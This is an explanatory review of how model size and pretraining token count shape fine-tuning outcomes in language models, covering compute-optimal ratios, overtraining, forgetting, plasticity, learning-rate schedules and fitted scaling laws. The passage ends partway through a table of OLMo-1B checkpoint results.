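# Pretraining tokens versus parameter count: how each changes what fine-tuning does to a language model

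## Two ways to scale a model, and how to tell their effects apart

Developers usually build a large language model, a neural network that predicts text, in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict each next piece, or token, of a very large body of general text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. Developers can scale up pretraining by giving the model more adjustable numbers, called parameters, or by training it on more text. Both improve the pretrained model, and early work found that both also made fine-tuning easier. Then Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) reported in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, performed worse after fine-tuning when it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens than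 when it had been pretrained on 2.3 trillion. So the two kinds of scaling may affect fine-tuning differently. Longer pretraining might give a model more internal mechanisms for fine-tuning to use, make its mechanisms easier to disrupt, or both.

### Weights, tokens, loss and circuits

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and N is their count. Text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and D is the number of tokens in pretraining. At each position in a text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of ln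 10, about 2.30, and a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Pretraining lowers the loss in many small steps. Each step uses a batch of text to compute which way to move every weight to lower the loss on that batch, then moves the weights slightly in that direction. The learning rate controls the size of the move. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model, so a researcher can fine-tune one from the middle of pretraining and another from the end, and compare the results.

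Full fine-tuning continues training in the same way and can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small number of added ones. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA of rank 8 replaces W with W + BA, where B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, and trains the 65,536 numbers in B and A, about 0.4% as many. This restricts the kinds of change that fine-tuning can make but not their size, so a LoRA run can still disturb a model considerably.

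A circuit, also called a mechanism, is a set of components inside a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the well-known induction circuit, one component marks each token with the identity of the token before it. A later component finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it, which lets the model complete an unusual name after seeing it once. Fine-tuning may work largely by mechanism reuse, meaning that it strengthens, weakens or redirects existing circuits and builds few new ones. If so, its success depends on which circuits pretraining has produced and how well they survive further changes to the weights.

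### The compute-optimal ratio, and why developers exceed it

Pretraining takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so a fixed amount of compute can train either a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) looked for the best split by training over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that N and D should grow in equal proportion. By their main estimates, a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on 20.2 billion tokens and one with 10 billion on 205.1 billion, which gives the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as the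 earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and was trained on less than a quarter as much text, and it did better on nearly every evaluation.

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss at the end of pretraining:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. The middle term shrinks as parameters grow, the last one as tokens grow. For a 1B model (one billion parameters) on 100 billion tokens the formula gives 2.39. Ten times the tokens would bring that down to 2.22, and ten times the parameters to 2.19. The two are not interchangeable without limit, though: however much text the 1B model gets, its parameter term stays at 0.35, and its loss cannot fall below about 2.04.

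The constants are in dispute. The main challenge is a replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which reconstructs part of the original data and shows that the published fit describes them poorly. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, derived a much higher optimal ratio from their own small models. Twenty tokens per parameter is best taken as a rule of thumb. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, it minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget.

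Most developers also have to run the model after training, which takes roughly 2N operations per token, so a smaller model needs less compute each time it is used. By the formula above, a 6B model trained on 100 billion tokens, which is close to the 20-token rule, reaches a loss of 2.22, and so does a 1B model trained on 1 trillion tokens. The 1B model takes more compute to train (6 × 10^21 operations against 3.6 × 10^21) but saves 10^10 operations on each token of use, so its total compute is lower after about 240 billion tokens of use. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this trade-off in general. In one of its examples, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13B model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use; training a 7B model for longer cuts the total compute by 17%. Hu and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off in actual runs. Their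 model with 36 million parameters took about four times the training compute to match one with 170 million, but then needed about a fifth as much compute for each use.

A model is overtrained if its pretraining went well past the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. This is different from overfitting, where a model learns its training examples at the expense of its performance on new ones. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models without repeating any text, at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the loss was still falling at the end.

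Released models have gone much further than that. According to Springer and colleagues, Meta's Llama-2-7B was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens, which is 257 per parameter, or 13 times the rule. Other accounts, including that of Sardana and colleagues, give 2 trillion, or 286 per parameter. Llama-3-8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, reached 1,875 per parameter. The highest ratios belong to very small models meant for phones and other cheap hardware. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 36 trillion tokens for every model in the family, down to one with 0.6 billion parameters. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M* announcement (March 2026) gives 28 trillion tokens for 350 million parameters, and its *LFM2.5-230M* announcement (June 2026) gives 19 trillion for 230 million. Google's Gemma 3 family shows that N and D are separate choices. According to Google's *gemma-3-270m* model card, the 270M model was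 trained on three times as much text as the 1B model.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Pretraining tokens (D) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175B | 0.3T | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70B | 1.4T | 20 |
| Llama-2-7B (2023) | 7B | 1.8T | 257 |
| Llama-3-8B (2024) | 8B | 15T | 1,875 |
| Gemma 3 1B (2025) | 1B | 2T | 2,000 |
| Gemma 3 270M (2025) | 0.27B | 6T | about 22,000 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 0.6B | 36T | 60,000 |
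| LFM2.5-350M (2026) | 0.35B | 28T | 80,000 |
| LFM2.5-230M (2026) | 0.23B | 19T | about 83,000 |

These ratios depend on which parameters a developer counts. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3 270M* explains that 170 million of that model's parameters are embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, and that the other 100 million make up the rest of the model. Counting just those 100 million raises the ratio from 22,000 to 60,000. Twofold or threefold differences between small models from different developers may therefore mean little.

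### Sensitivity, plasticity and forgetting

"Harder to fine-tune" can describe several failures. Suppose a researcher runs two tests on an early and a late checkpoint of one model. She first adds random noise of a fixed size to the weights of each. She then fine-tunes the clean checkpoints on medical questions, using the same settings for both. The figures below are invented.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
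|---|---|---|
| Loss on general text, before any change | 3.00 | 2.80 |
| Loss on general text, after the noise | 3.10 | 3.05 |
| Loss on general text, after fine-tuning | 3.15 | 3.20 |
| Loss on medical questions, before fine-tuning | 2.50 | 2.40 |
| Loss on medical questions, after fine-tuning | 1.50 | 1.40 |

Sensitivity is the rise in pretraining loss for a weight change of a given size. Here the noise raises this loss by 0.10 for the early checkpoint and 0.25 for the late one, so the late one is more sensitive. Plasticity is how well a model learns a new task when trained further. The late checkpoint is no less plastic than the early one, since both improve by 1.00 on the medical questions and the late one finishes with the lower loss. Forgetting is the loss of pretrained abilities through fine-tuning. It is 0.15 for the early checkpoint and 0.40 for the late one, which leaves the late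 one worse than the early one at everything except medicine.

Springer and colleagues use the term catastrophic overtraining for this outcome, in which longer pretraining improves the base model but worsens the model that results from a later modification. It occurs only when the extra damage from the modification exceeds the late checkpoint's initial lead, so higher sensitivity alone is not enough. In the example, noise removes 0.15 of the late checkpoint's 0.20 lead, leaving it still ahead (3.05 against 3.10). The token count at which the damage overtakes the lead is the inflection point, and it depends on the modification. The late checkpoint is past the inflection point for this fine-tuning run but not for this dose of noise.

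A sensitive model may still forget very little if it needs only small weight changes to learn the new task. Experiments are more informative when they measure old and new abilities separately, because a single benchmark average after fine-tuning cannot distinguish a model that learned less from one that forgot more. In their small-scale work, Springer and colleagues tracked perplexity both on C4, the web text collection they had used for pretraining, and on held-out examples of the fine-tuning task.

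### Four ways to compare models

Any experiment that changes N or D also changes the tokens per parameter, the pretraining loss or both. The later evidence comes from four experimental designs, each of which holds a different quantity constant. The losses in this table come from the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues.

| Comparison | Example pair | Tokens per parameter | Predicted pretraining loss |
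|---|---|---|---|
| Vary D at fixed N | 1B on 100B tokens; 1B on 1T | 100; 1,000 | 2.39; 2.22 |
| Vary N at fixed D | 1B on 100B tokens; 10B on 100B | 100; 10 | 2.39; 2.19 |
| Match tokens per parameter | 1B on 100B tokens; 10B on 1T | 100; 100 | 2.39; 2.03 |
| Match pretraining loss | 1B on 1T tokens; 6B on 100B | 1,000; 17 | 2.22; 2.22 |

Varying D at fixed N is the most direct test of longer pretraining. Springer and colleagues did this with models of 15 to 90 million parameters, using budgets from 4 to 128 billion tokens. Their 30M model was trained on about 130 to about 4,300 tokens per parameter, a range that includes Llama-3-8B's ratio at a tiny fraction of its size. These experiments cannot show whether such a small model is a good proxy for a large one.

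Researchers can compare model sizes at fixed D by using families of models that share a training set. They widely use the Pythia models for this sort of work; *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) lists about 300 billion tokens for both the 160M and the 410M version. Qwen3 is another such family. Two of Liquid AI's models also allow this comparison, since the model card for *LFM2.5-1.2B-Base* gives the same 28 trillion tokens as for the 350M model. However, the larger model always has fewer tokens per parameter, so it is less overtrained. Pythia-160M has about 1,900 tokens per parameter and Pythia-410M about 730, so if the larger one fine-tunes better, either its size or its lower ratio could be the reason.

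Matching the ratio of tokens to parameters removes that ambiguity, but to match a 1B model trained on 3 trillion tokens, a 7B model would need 21 trillion tokens and about 49 times the compute. Sardana and colleagues grouped their runs by this ratio and found that, at 20 tokens per parameter or more, extra compute lowered the loss at nearly the same rate whatever the ratio. Their result covers only pretraining, so the ratio could still affect how a model responds to fine-tuning.

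Comparing models with the same pretraining loss shows whether it matters if they reached that loss through more parameters or more tokens. This comparison is the closest to a developer's choice between a large model and a small, long-trained one. It requires measured losses, not just losses predicted from the formula. When Sardana and colleagues refitted the formula to include their very long runs, they found that the original procedure overestimates the benefit of extra tokens at high token-to-parameter ratios. Their constants give the pair in the last row of the table different predicted losses, 2.44 for the 1B model and 2.35 for the 6B model. Even when measured losses match, they are averages, and the two models may be good at different things.

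### Learning-rate schedules and checkpoints from a single run

The learning rate also changes during pretraining, which complicates every comparison across D. Developers raise it from near zero to a peak over a short warmup and then, in most runs, lower it again. This planned reduction is called learning-rate decay, or annealing. It lets the weights settle after large early steps have moved them far from their initial values.

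The cosine schedule spreads the decay over the whole run. Leaving out the warmup, the formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) becomes

η(t) = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/T))

where t is the current step, T the last one, and η the learning rate. Decay usually ends at between 0 and 10% of the peak, according to Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. In a run of 1 trillion tokens that ends at 10%, the learning rate stands at 87% of its peak after 250 billion tokens, 55% after 500 billion and 23% after 750 billion.

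The warmup-stable-decay schedule, which Hu and colleagues proposed under that name, holds the learning rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only in a short final phase, when the loss drops abruptly. In their tests, a decay over the last 10% of the tokens was enough to match or beat a cosine run of the same length, but 2.5% was not enough. They also found that the weights moved less at each step during the decay than before it, even though the loss fell faster.

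In the cosine run above, the final checkpoint was trained on twice as much text as the one at 500 billion tokens, but its learning rate is also less than a fifth as high. If it fine-tunes worse, the cause may be the extra text or the learning-rate decay. Under warmup-stable-decay, checkpoints from the stable phase share one learning rate, so the problem arises when they are compared with the final checkpoint, the only one that has been through the decay. Springer and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in their experiments on public checkpoints, where each token count came with a different final learning rate. The type of text can also change during pretraining. After the first 30 trillion tokens, Qwen3's developers switched to a higher-quality mixture for about 5 trillion more and sped up the learning-rate decay at the same time.

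This confusion has misled the field before. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used one fixed learning-rate schedule for all their models and advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of that advice to losses measured partway through a schedule. A model halfway through a long cosine schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ended at that point, so these measurements made short runs look worse than they were. After fitting the schedule to each run, Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing both model size and training text by roughly 3.2 times for the same increase in compute.

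The remedy is to train a separate model for each token count and complete the learning rate decay in every run. Springer and colleagues did this in their controlled experiments, decaying every learning rate to zero so that models with different token counts finished at the same rate. Separate runs of 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 billion tokens require 2.5 trillion tokens in total. Warmup-stable-decay requires fewer, because a researcher can save checkpoints along a single stable run and give each its own short decay. If the decay takes up the last 10% of each model's tokens, the same four models require 1.15 trillion.

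Separate runs can end at the same learning rate, but a longer run still has a longer decay, so the effects of token count and decay are only partly separated. Separating them fully requires keeping N and D fixed and changing only the schedule. Yano and colleagues ran this experiment as part of a dispute that began in 2025 over whether token count or decay leaves models in sharper regions, where the loss curves steeply upward around the weights.

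## 2020 to early 2024: both kinds of scale eased fine-tuning, parameters more than tokens

Nearly every comparison published before that dispute found that more parameters or more pretraining improved fine-tuning. But the experiments measured different things, and few varied a language model's token count while keeping its size constant.

An early exception came from the work on T5, a family of language models. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) compared a model with 220 million parameters pretrained on about 34 billion tokens with the same design pretrained on about 1 trillion. After fine-tuning, the longer-trained version did better on all seven benchmark scores, and its average on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose from 71.4 to 73.9. T5 models with 220 million, 770 million and 11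 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 1 trillion tokens, averaged 76.2, 82.3 and 88.9 on SuperGLUE. Extra parameters therefore helped more, since 3.5 times the parameters added 6.1 points and roughly 30 times the tokens added 2.5. The comparison is rough because the T5 models used an improved training recipe and the two sets of scores come from different portions of the benchmark. Still, Raffel and colleagues reached the same view from their own trials, where a larger model trained for fewer steps often beat a smaller one trained on more data.

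At 1 trillion tokens, the 220M model had about 4,500 tokens per parameter, a higher ratio than OLMo-1B had when its fine-tuned performance fell. This does not refute the 2025 result, because testing only two token counts would not reveal a peak between them. T5 models also learn to fill gaps in text, whereas OLMo-1B learned to predict the next token. The T5 models' learning rate followed an inverse-square-root schedule, which falls slowly and never reaches zero.

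### Intrinsic dimension

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) argued in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning does not have to find a good value for each of a model's parameters. This would explain why a few thousand examples are often enough to fine-tune a model with hundreds of millions of parameters. They measured a task's intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of adjustable values that lets training reach a satisfactory result. Li and colleagues had introduced the idea in 2018 for neural networks in general.

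The method restricts fine-tuning to a random subspace. Let θ₀ be the list of a model's N pretrained weights. The weights during fine-tuning are

θ = θ₀ + Pv

where v is a short list of d adjustable numbers and P is a random matrix with N rows and d columns. P stays fixed, and training changes only v, which starts at zero so that the model starts from its pretrained weights. Each number in v shifts all N weights at once, in one random direction. With d = 2, for example, fine-tuning can move the weights only across a randomly oriented flat sheet that passes through θ₀. The researcher repeats the training with different values of d and looks for the smallest one that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. This number is called d₉₀. If full fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, d₉₀ is the smallest d that gives at least 76.5%.

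Storing P for RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million parameters, would take 1.42 terabytes at d = 1,000, so Aghajanyan and colleagues used a structured random transform that computes Pv without storing P. In their main version, they also used one of the d numbers for each layer to scale that layer's changes. Random directions are a crude choice, so the true minimum is probably lower than their estimates. They tested four models on two tasks, MRPC and QQP. In MRPC, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, with about 3,700 training examples. QQP is the same task for pairs of questions, with about 363,000 examples.

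| Model | d₉₀ on MRPC | d₉₀ on QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

The 207 numbers that adapt RoBERTa-Large to MRPC take up less than a kilobyte. Nearly everything the task requires must therefore come from the pretrained weights, as we would expect if fine-tuning works by mechanism reuse. But the experiment included no analysis of circuits, so it doesn't show whether the 207 numbers redirect a few existing circuits or change the model in a more complicated way.

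Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch for 200,000 steps and estimated its intrinsic dimension, d₉₀, on six tasks every 10,000 steps. d₉₀ fell steadily during pretraining, although pretraining did not target those tasks. Easy tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, had a lower d₉₀ than hard ones at every checkpoint. Some early checkpoints have no estimate, either because full fine-tuning did no better than always guessing the most common answer or because training in the subspace was unstable. The 90% threshold is relative to each checkpoint's own score with full fine-tuning, and checkpoints with a lower d₉₀ tended to score higher. Later checkpoints therefore generally reached a higher threshold with fewer trained parameters.

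The evidence on model size is weaker. The right experiment would have been to train one design at many sizes on the same text, but that was beyond the team's resources. Instead, they measured d₉₀ on MRPC for existing models from eight families, including BERT, RoBERTa and T5. Larger models had lower values, and other datasets showed the same trend. But the families differ in training text, training objective and amount of training, and RoBERTa models had lower values than others of similar size, so size was clearly not the only influence. Comparing models within a family helps a little, and in the table above, the Large model has a lower d₉₀ than the Base model in all four comparisons.

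Intrinsic dimension measures plasticity. It counts the directions in which fine-tuning needs to move the weights, but doesn't measure how far they must move or how fine-tuning affects the model's other abilities.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that lower pretraining loss, which more parameters and more tokens each bring, does not fully explain these trends. On simplified datasets, they produced models with the same, lowest possible pretraining loss by training on after the loss had converged, by enlarging the model and by changing the training algorithm. The models still performed differently on later tasks, and the one in the flattest region of the loss surface transferred best. They also proved that ordinary gradient descent on small random batches favours flatter regions. This implies that further training should make a model easier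 to adapt, whereas Springer and colleagues would later report the opposite. However, real pretraining on web text stops well short of the lowest possible loss, so the result may not carry over.

### Forgetting in larger and longer-pretrained models

*Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) is the most thorough early study of forgetting, though it used mainly image classifiers. Ramasesh and colleagues pretrained networks on about 14 million labelled images, fine-tuned them to tell apart five kinds of object (task A), and then fine-tuned them on five other kinds (task B). They measured how far accuracy on task A fell while the networks learned task B. This drop depends on the learning rate and on when training stops, so they tried many combinations and recorded the best accuracy on task B available at each level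 of accuracy on task A, a curve they call the forgetting frontier.

Larger pretrained models forgot much less. A vision transformer with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on task A, while one with 86.7 million lost less than half a percent. ResNets, an older design, followed the same trend. Larger pretrained models also start out better at task A, so the team tested whether this was the reason by stopping task A training early for pretrained ResNets, when they were no better at it than ResNets without pretraining. The pretrained ones still forgot less, and among those without pretraining, larger models did not clearly forget less than smaller ones. Part of the reason may be that larger pretrained models represent different classes with less overlap, so training on one class should disturb another less. On a scale where zero means that the representations of two classes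 are perpendicular, the average overlap between classes from the two tasks was 0.47 in a pretrained ResNet and 0.91 in one without pretraining, and it fell as pretrained models grew.

Longer pretraining also helped. Ramasesh and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of one vision transformer, taken at 50,000-step intervals from 50,000 to 250,000 pretraining steps. Later checkpoints did better on the new tasks and had better forgetting frontiers. Across their other models and task sequences, more pretraining never made a frontier worse. In a separate test, they varied the number of pretraining images. A model pretrained on one sixteenth of the dataset forgot only about 3%, and more images reduced this further.

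For language models, these results show only the effect of size, because the team did not vary the amount of pretraining. They fine-tuned models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters on film reviews and then on Wikipedia, and found that the best joint accuracy on the two rose with size.

They also mostly measured how well a model retains its first fine-tuning task, whereas the later dispute concerns abilities learned in pretraining. The team tested those abilities by running fully pretrained models on the original pretraining task before and after fine-tuning on photos of either everyday objects (CIFAR-10) or house numbers (SVHN), and the losses were often severe.

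| Model | Accuracy on pretraining task | After CIFAR-10 | After SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest vision transformer (5.7M) | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Largest vision transformer (86.7M) | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% |
| Smallest ResNet (14.0M) | 37.9% | 12.3% | 0.01% |
| Largest ResNet (62.6M) | 44.6% | 20.8% | 0.3% |

The larger vision transformer kept far more than the smaller one, but even the largest ResNet lost almost everything after training on house numbers. The team did not report how these losses depend on pretraining length.

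### Earlier signs that training can reduce plasticity

Research outside language modelling had already found that training on one dataset can leave a network worse at learning from the next. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an 18-layer image network on half of a dataset and then on all of it. The network reached 74.4% accuracy on new images, against 78.0% for one trained from scratch on the full dataset. In a similar experiment, a few passes through the first half were enough to lower the network's final accuracy. It helped to shrink all the weights towards zero and add a little random noise before the second round of training.

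Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, followed the effect over much longer sequences. They trained a network on thousands of tasks, one after another, each of which required it to distinguish two kinds of image. The network classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did little better than a simple linear classifier, and at some learning rates it did worse. In related experiments, many of the network's units became inactive or redundant. The team prevented the decline by continually resetting a few of the least-used units to random values.

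There were good reasons to think that language models would escape this. Ash and Adams pretrained networks on one image dataset, then trained them on varying fractions of another. Starting from the pretrained weights usually helped when the second dataset was small, but a fresh start was often better when it was large. Fine-tuning a language model is normally like the small-dataset case, because the fine-tuning set is tiny compared with the billions of tokens used in pretraining. A language model also changes task only once or twice, not thousands of times, and Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity loss may not occur at all over a small number of tasks. In a test on images of digits, they found the problem worst in their smallest networks, though even the largest showed some of it. None of these experiments used language models, which Dohare and colleagues acknowledge would have cost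 too much to study systematically.

One early study did find something similar in language models, under narrow conditions. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained models on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and compared them with models of the same size that had seen only Python. They asked how much extra Python the second kind of model would need to match the first, and called this amount the effective data transferred. When Python was scarce, it followed

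D_T = k · D_F^0.18 · N^0.38

where D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, N the number of parameters and k a constant. Ten times the parameters therefore made pretraining worth about 2.4 times as much Python.

With more than about 100 million characters of Python to train on, models with 1 million parameters did better if they had not been pretrained on English. Small pretrained models failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times the code that a model trained from scratch needs to come close to its best possible performance. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, suggesting that pretraining had hardened the weights. They had tuned their training settings for models starting from scratch, and thought that better settings might remove the effect and that large models might not show it. Overtraining might also explain it. All their models were pretrained on the same 24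 billion characters of English, so the smallest had the most text per parameter. Because the team never varied the amount of pretraining text, their results do not distinguish the effect of small size from that of overtraining.

### A scaling law for fine-tuning

In *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the first large study to vary both parameters and pretraining tokens and fit an exponent for each. They pretrained two sets of bilingual models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters, one set on about 283 billion tokens of English and German, the other on about 206 billion tokens of English and Chinese. To vary the token count, they used checkpoints of the 1B models, starting at 84 billion tokens. They fine-tuned the models on English-German translation, English-Chinese translation and news summarization in four languages. Full fine-tuning used 100,000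 to 25 million examples, depending on the task. They also tested LoRA and prompt tuning, which trains a short list of artificial input tokens and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

They described the loss on the new task, after fine-tuning, with the law

L = A / (X^α · D_f^β) + E

Here D_f is the number of fine-tuning examples, and X is either the parameter count N or the pretraining token count D, each with its own A and α. E is the loss that remains however large X and D_f become, and the rest is the reducible loss. Because the law multiplies X^α by D_f^β, doubling the parameters removes a fraction 1 − 2^(−α) of the reducible loss, whether the developer has a thousand fine-tuning examples or a million.

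The last column below gives m, the factor by which tokens would have to increase to match the effect of doubling the parameters. Setting 2^(−α_N) equal to m^(−α_D), where α_N and α_D are the exponents for parameters and tokens, gives m = 2^(α_N/α_D).

| Task and method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for pretraining tokens | Token multiple that matches doubling N |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-German, full fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.21 | 5.6 |
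| English-Chinese, full fine-tuning | 0.34 | 0.17 | 4.0 |
| Summarization, full fine-tuning | 0.24 | 0.11 | 4.5 |
| English-German, LoRA | 0.36 | 0.18 | 4.0 |
| English-Chinese, LoRA | 0.31 | 0.18 | 3.3 |
| Summarization, LoRA | 0.11 | 0.073 | 2.8 |

Parameters have a larger exponent than tokens in every row, and prompt tuning gave the same ordering on all three tasks. The advantage comes from pretrained parameters; adding trainable ones by raising the rank of LoRA made almost no difference.

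For English-German translation with full fine-tuning on 1 million examples, the fitted constants give the 1B model a loss of about 1.06 after 283 billion pretraining tokens, of which 0.75 is irreducible and 0.31 reducible. Doubling the parameters multiplies the reducible part by 2^(−0.52), or about 0.70, which brings the loss to 0.97. Doubling the tokens multiplies it by 2^(−0.21), or about 0.86, which brings the loss to 1.02. To reach 0.97 with 1 billion parameters, a developer would need 5.6 times the tokens, or about 1.6 trillion. That would take 5.6 times the original pretraining compute, while the 2B model would take only twice as much. The smaller model would still need less compute to run afterwards.

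Some of this advantage has nothing to do with fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of tokens only on their smallest models, which were already overtrained, with between 84 and 283 tokens per parameter. Extra tokens also lower the pretraining loss less in models that are already overtrained. By the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, a 1B model with 283 billion tokens would need about 3.4 times the tokens to match the pretraining loss of a 2B model. The formula describes different models and text, so the figure is only a guide, but it suggests that well over half of the 5.6 was there before fine-tuning. The two exponents might have been closer if the team had varied tokens on the 16B model, which had only about 18 per parameter.

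### How far the law can be trusted

Zhang and colleagues estimated the token exponents from checkpoints of a single pretraining run for each language pair, which saved compute but which they describe as less than ideal. Under their cosine schedule, the learning rate was still at about 80% of its peak when the English-German model reached 84 billion tokens, and at 10% when it reached 283 billion. This could bias the estimated benefit of tokens in either direction. As in the 2020 work of Kaplan and colleagues, the early checkpoints make short pretraining look worse than it is, which exaggerates the benefit. But if decay itself makes a model harder to fine-tune, it affects the final checkpoint most, which would understate the benefit.

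The exponents for parameters also have problems. The team fitted them to four model sizes and held out the 16B models as a test. The English-Chinese 16B model did worse than the law predicted, probably because its pretraining had been unstable. The team also chose the fine-tuning learning rate on the 1B model and used it for every size, which may have hurt the larger models' results.

The worked example uses the largest exponent in the table, which is also the one least connected to translation quality. In most settings, lower perplexity went closely with better scores on BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. For full fine-tuning on English-German, however, the correlation across model sizes was only −0.18, where −1 would be perfect agreement. The 30% cut means the model became better at predicting the reference translations, but its own translations may not have improved.

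All three tasks are narrow, and the input largely determines what a good output contains. Zhang and colleagues caution that larger and more varied pretraining data might matter more for creative writing. The law also predicts loss only on the task the model is learning, so it doesn't measure how much the model forgets. They examined one kind of forgetting separately, by testing whether fine-tuned models could still pick up a task from one or five examples in the prompt. Full fine-tuning reduced this ability in most cases, often by more when there was more fine-tuning data. LoRA and prompt tuning preserved most of it, whatever the model's size or token count.

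With a positive exponent, the law cannot represent harm from longer pretraining, because A/X^α always falls as X rises. If extra tokens began to hurt, the fit would show only a smaller exponent or a larger error. The errors were small, which makes a sharp rise in loss between 84 and 283 billion tokens unlikely. But they don't settle the form of the law, because a version for tokens that adds separate terms for pretraining and fine-tuning data predicted held-out results about as well on English-German and slightly better on summarization.

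The law also has an implausible consequence at the other extreme. With enough pretraining tokens, a 1B model would reach the irreducible loss on any task after seeing a handful of examples. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, tested a form that avoids this:

L = (A / p^α + G) / f^β + E

Here p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and G is the transfer gap. Even after unlimited pretraining, a reducible loss of G/f^β remains, and only more fine-tuning data can lower it. Barnett fitted the law to 15 checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B, each fine-tuned on small samples from five datasets. The gap was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and 2.57 for biographies set in a fictional world. At the last checkpoint, the term A/p^α had shrunk to about 0.04 for the papers and 0.05 for the biographies. With these constants, doubling the pretraining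 steps would cut the reducible loss by about 8% on the papers and by less than 1% on the biographies.

So the benefit of extra tokens can run out, and may do so early for unfamiliar material. But this curve, too, can level off but cannot show a decline. Its data end at about 107 tokens per parameter, and Zhang and colleagues' data end at 283. OLMo-1B's fine-tuned performance declined only after 2.3 trillion tokens, about eight times as many as in the longest run of either study.

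## 2024: fine-tuning checkpoints from along one pretraining run

In 2024, researchers could study much longer pretraining because two small open models, OLMo-1B and TinyLlama, had public checkpoints covering up to about 3 trillion tokens. Three teams fine-tuned these checkpoints. One found that longer pretraining increased the gain from fine-tuning at first, then stopped helping. Another found that late checkpoints were worse at both learning new facts and keeping old abilities. The third found that further training undid an earlier round of fine-tuning faster in late checkpoints than in early ones.

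### Gains from fine-tuning level off

In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned eight checkpoints of OLMo-1B, from training step 1,000 to the final release. They ran full fine-tuning separately on four tasks, with 6,000 examples each: summarizing news (XSum), writing questions (SocialIQa), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and detecting paraphrases (PAWS). They also tuned each checkpoint on TÜLU, a mixture of instruction datasets, and tested it on question-answering and reasoning benchmarks. Every test prompt included four worked examples, which showed even the untuned checkpoints what kind of answer to give.

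The untuned model improved early in pretraining and then levelled off on some test datasets, such as HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. It never improved on MNLI, XSum or BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no reading questions. The table gives the average gain from fine-tuning for each of these two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1 that mixes accuracy with overlap between generated and reference text. The token counts are derived from Springer and colleagues' list of OLMo-1B checkpoints.

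| Training step | Pretraining tokens | Gain on datasets learned in pretraining | Gain on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004T | 0.048 | 0.062 |
| 18,000 | 0.08T | 0.048 | 0.149 |
| 342,000 | 1.4T | 0.004 | 0.286 |
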